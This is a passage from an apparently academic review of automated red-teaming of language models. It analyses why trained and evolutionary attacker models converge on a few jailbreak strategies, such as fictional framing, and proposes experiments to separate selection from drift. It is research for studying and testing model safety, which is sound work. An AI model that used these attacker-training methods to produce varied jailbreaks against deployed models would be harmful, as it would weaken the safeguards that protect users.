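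Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, the system by Wang and colleagues that trains several attackers, rewards variety of strategy more directly. It assigns an attacker a risk category and attack style, then multiplies the toxicity score by the judges' probabilities that the attack fits both. An attacker that uses the same style every time therefore receives little reward. The system covered more of its grid than REINFORCE or GFlowNet attackers, though its judges gave it the same advantage as in the comparison with Rainbow Teaming.

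### Copying candidates and shifting probability

Selection can narrow a population and a single model at a similar rate, even though they store their attacks differently. Suppose half of all prompts use framing A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and half use framing B, which succeeds 50%. Under roulette selection without mutation or crossover, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After ten generations, A makes up about 86% of the population.

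In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies a framing's probability by e raised to its average advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average advantages of A and B differ by about 0.2, so the ratio between their probabilities grows by a factor of about 1.22 per update. Real training uses different step sizes and limits how far the model can move, but a small, steady difference in success can still compound, much as the best candidate takes over a population.

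The losing framing can disappear completely from a population, while a language model still gives it some probability, though perhaps too little for it to appear in thousands of samples. Researchers usually penalize the attacker for moving far from the original model, which preserves some variety. Hong and colleagues found that strengthening this penalty made attacks more varied but less effective.

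Narrowing may also spread more easily in a single model than in a population, where copying one prompt leaves the others unchanged, because all of a model's prompts depend on the same weights. If a fictional framing works for one request, training can make the attacker more likely to use it for unrelated requests too. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this kind of repetition across requests, though the strategy instructions they gave the attacker may have contributed.

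### Is selecting on success the cause?

These experiments show that attacks can lose variety without a population, crossover or the copying of individual prompts. Lee and colleagues trained their REINFORCE and GFlowNet attackers from the same starting model and against the same target, but only REINFORCE collapsed to one prompt, which shows that the training goal matters. Selecting on success alone is therefore a plausible common cause of the loss of variety in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning.

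The evidence doesn't establish that it is the only cause, or that it accounts for the same share of the lost variety in both kinds of search. Both also rely on language models, which produce some kinds of text more often than others. Tava's measure partly accounts for this by using the untrained attacker as the baseline. But Tava tested only one training setup and never ran it with a fixed target. Teaching the target to refuse successful attacks might have pushed the attacker to vary its approach, or left fewer approaches that worked. The judge may also have favoured replies to fictional framings.

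Repeated updates might reduce variety even when the reward is unrelated to success, much as genetic drift does. Researchers could test this by giving rewards at random, as Lehman and Stanley did in the maze. They could use the same language model as the trained attacker and as the mutator in a genetic algorithm, and give both methods the same target, judge and number of replies. They would then run each method with random rewards and with rewards for success. If both methods lost much more variety when rewarded for success, that would be strong evidence that selection on success causes the loss. If random rewards narrowed the attacks just as much, drift would be the better explanation.
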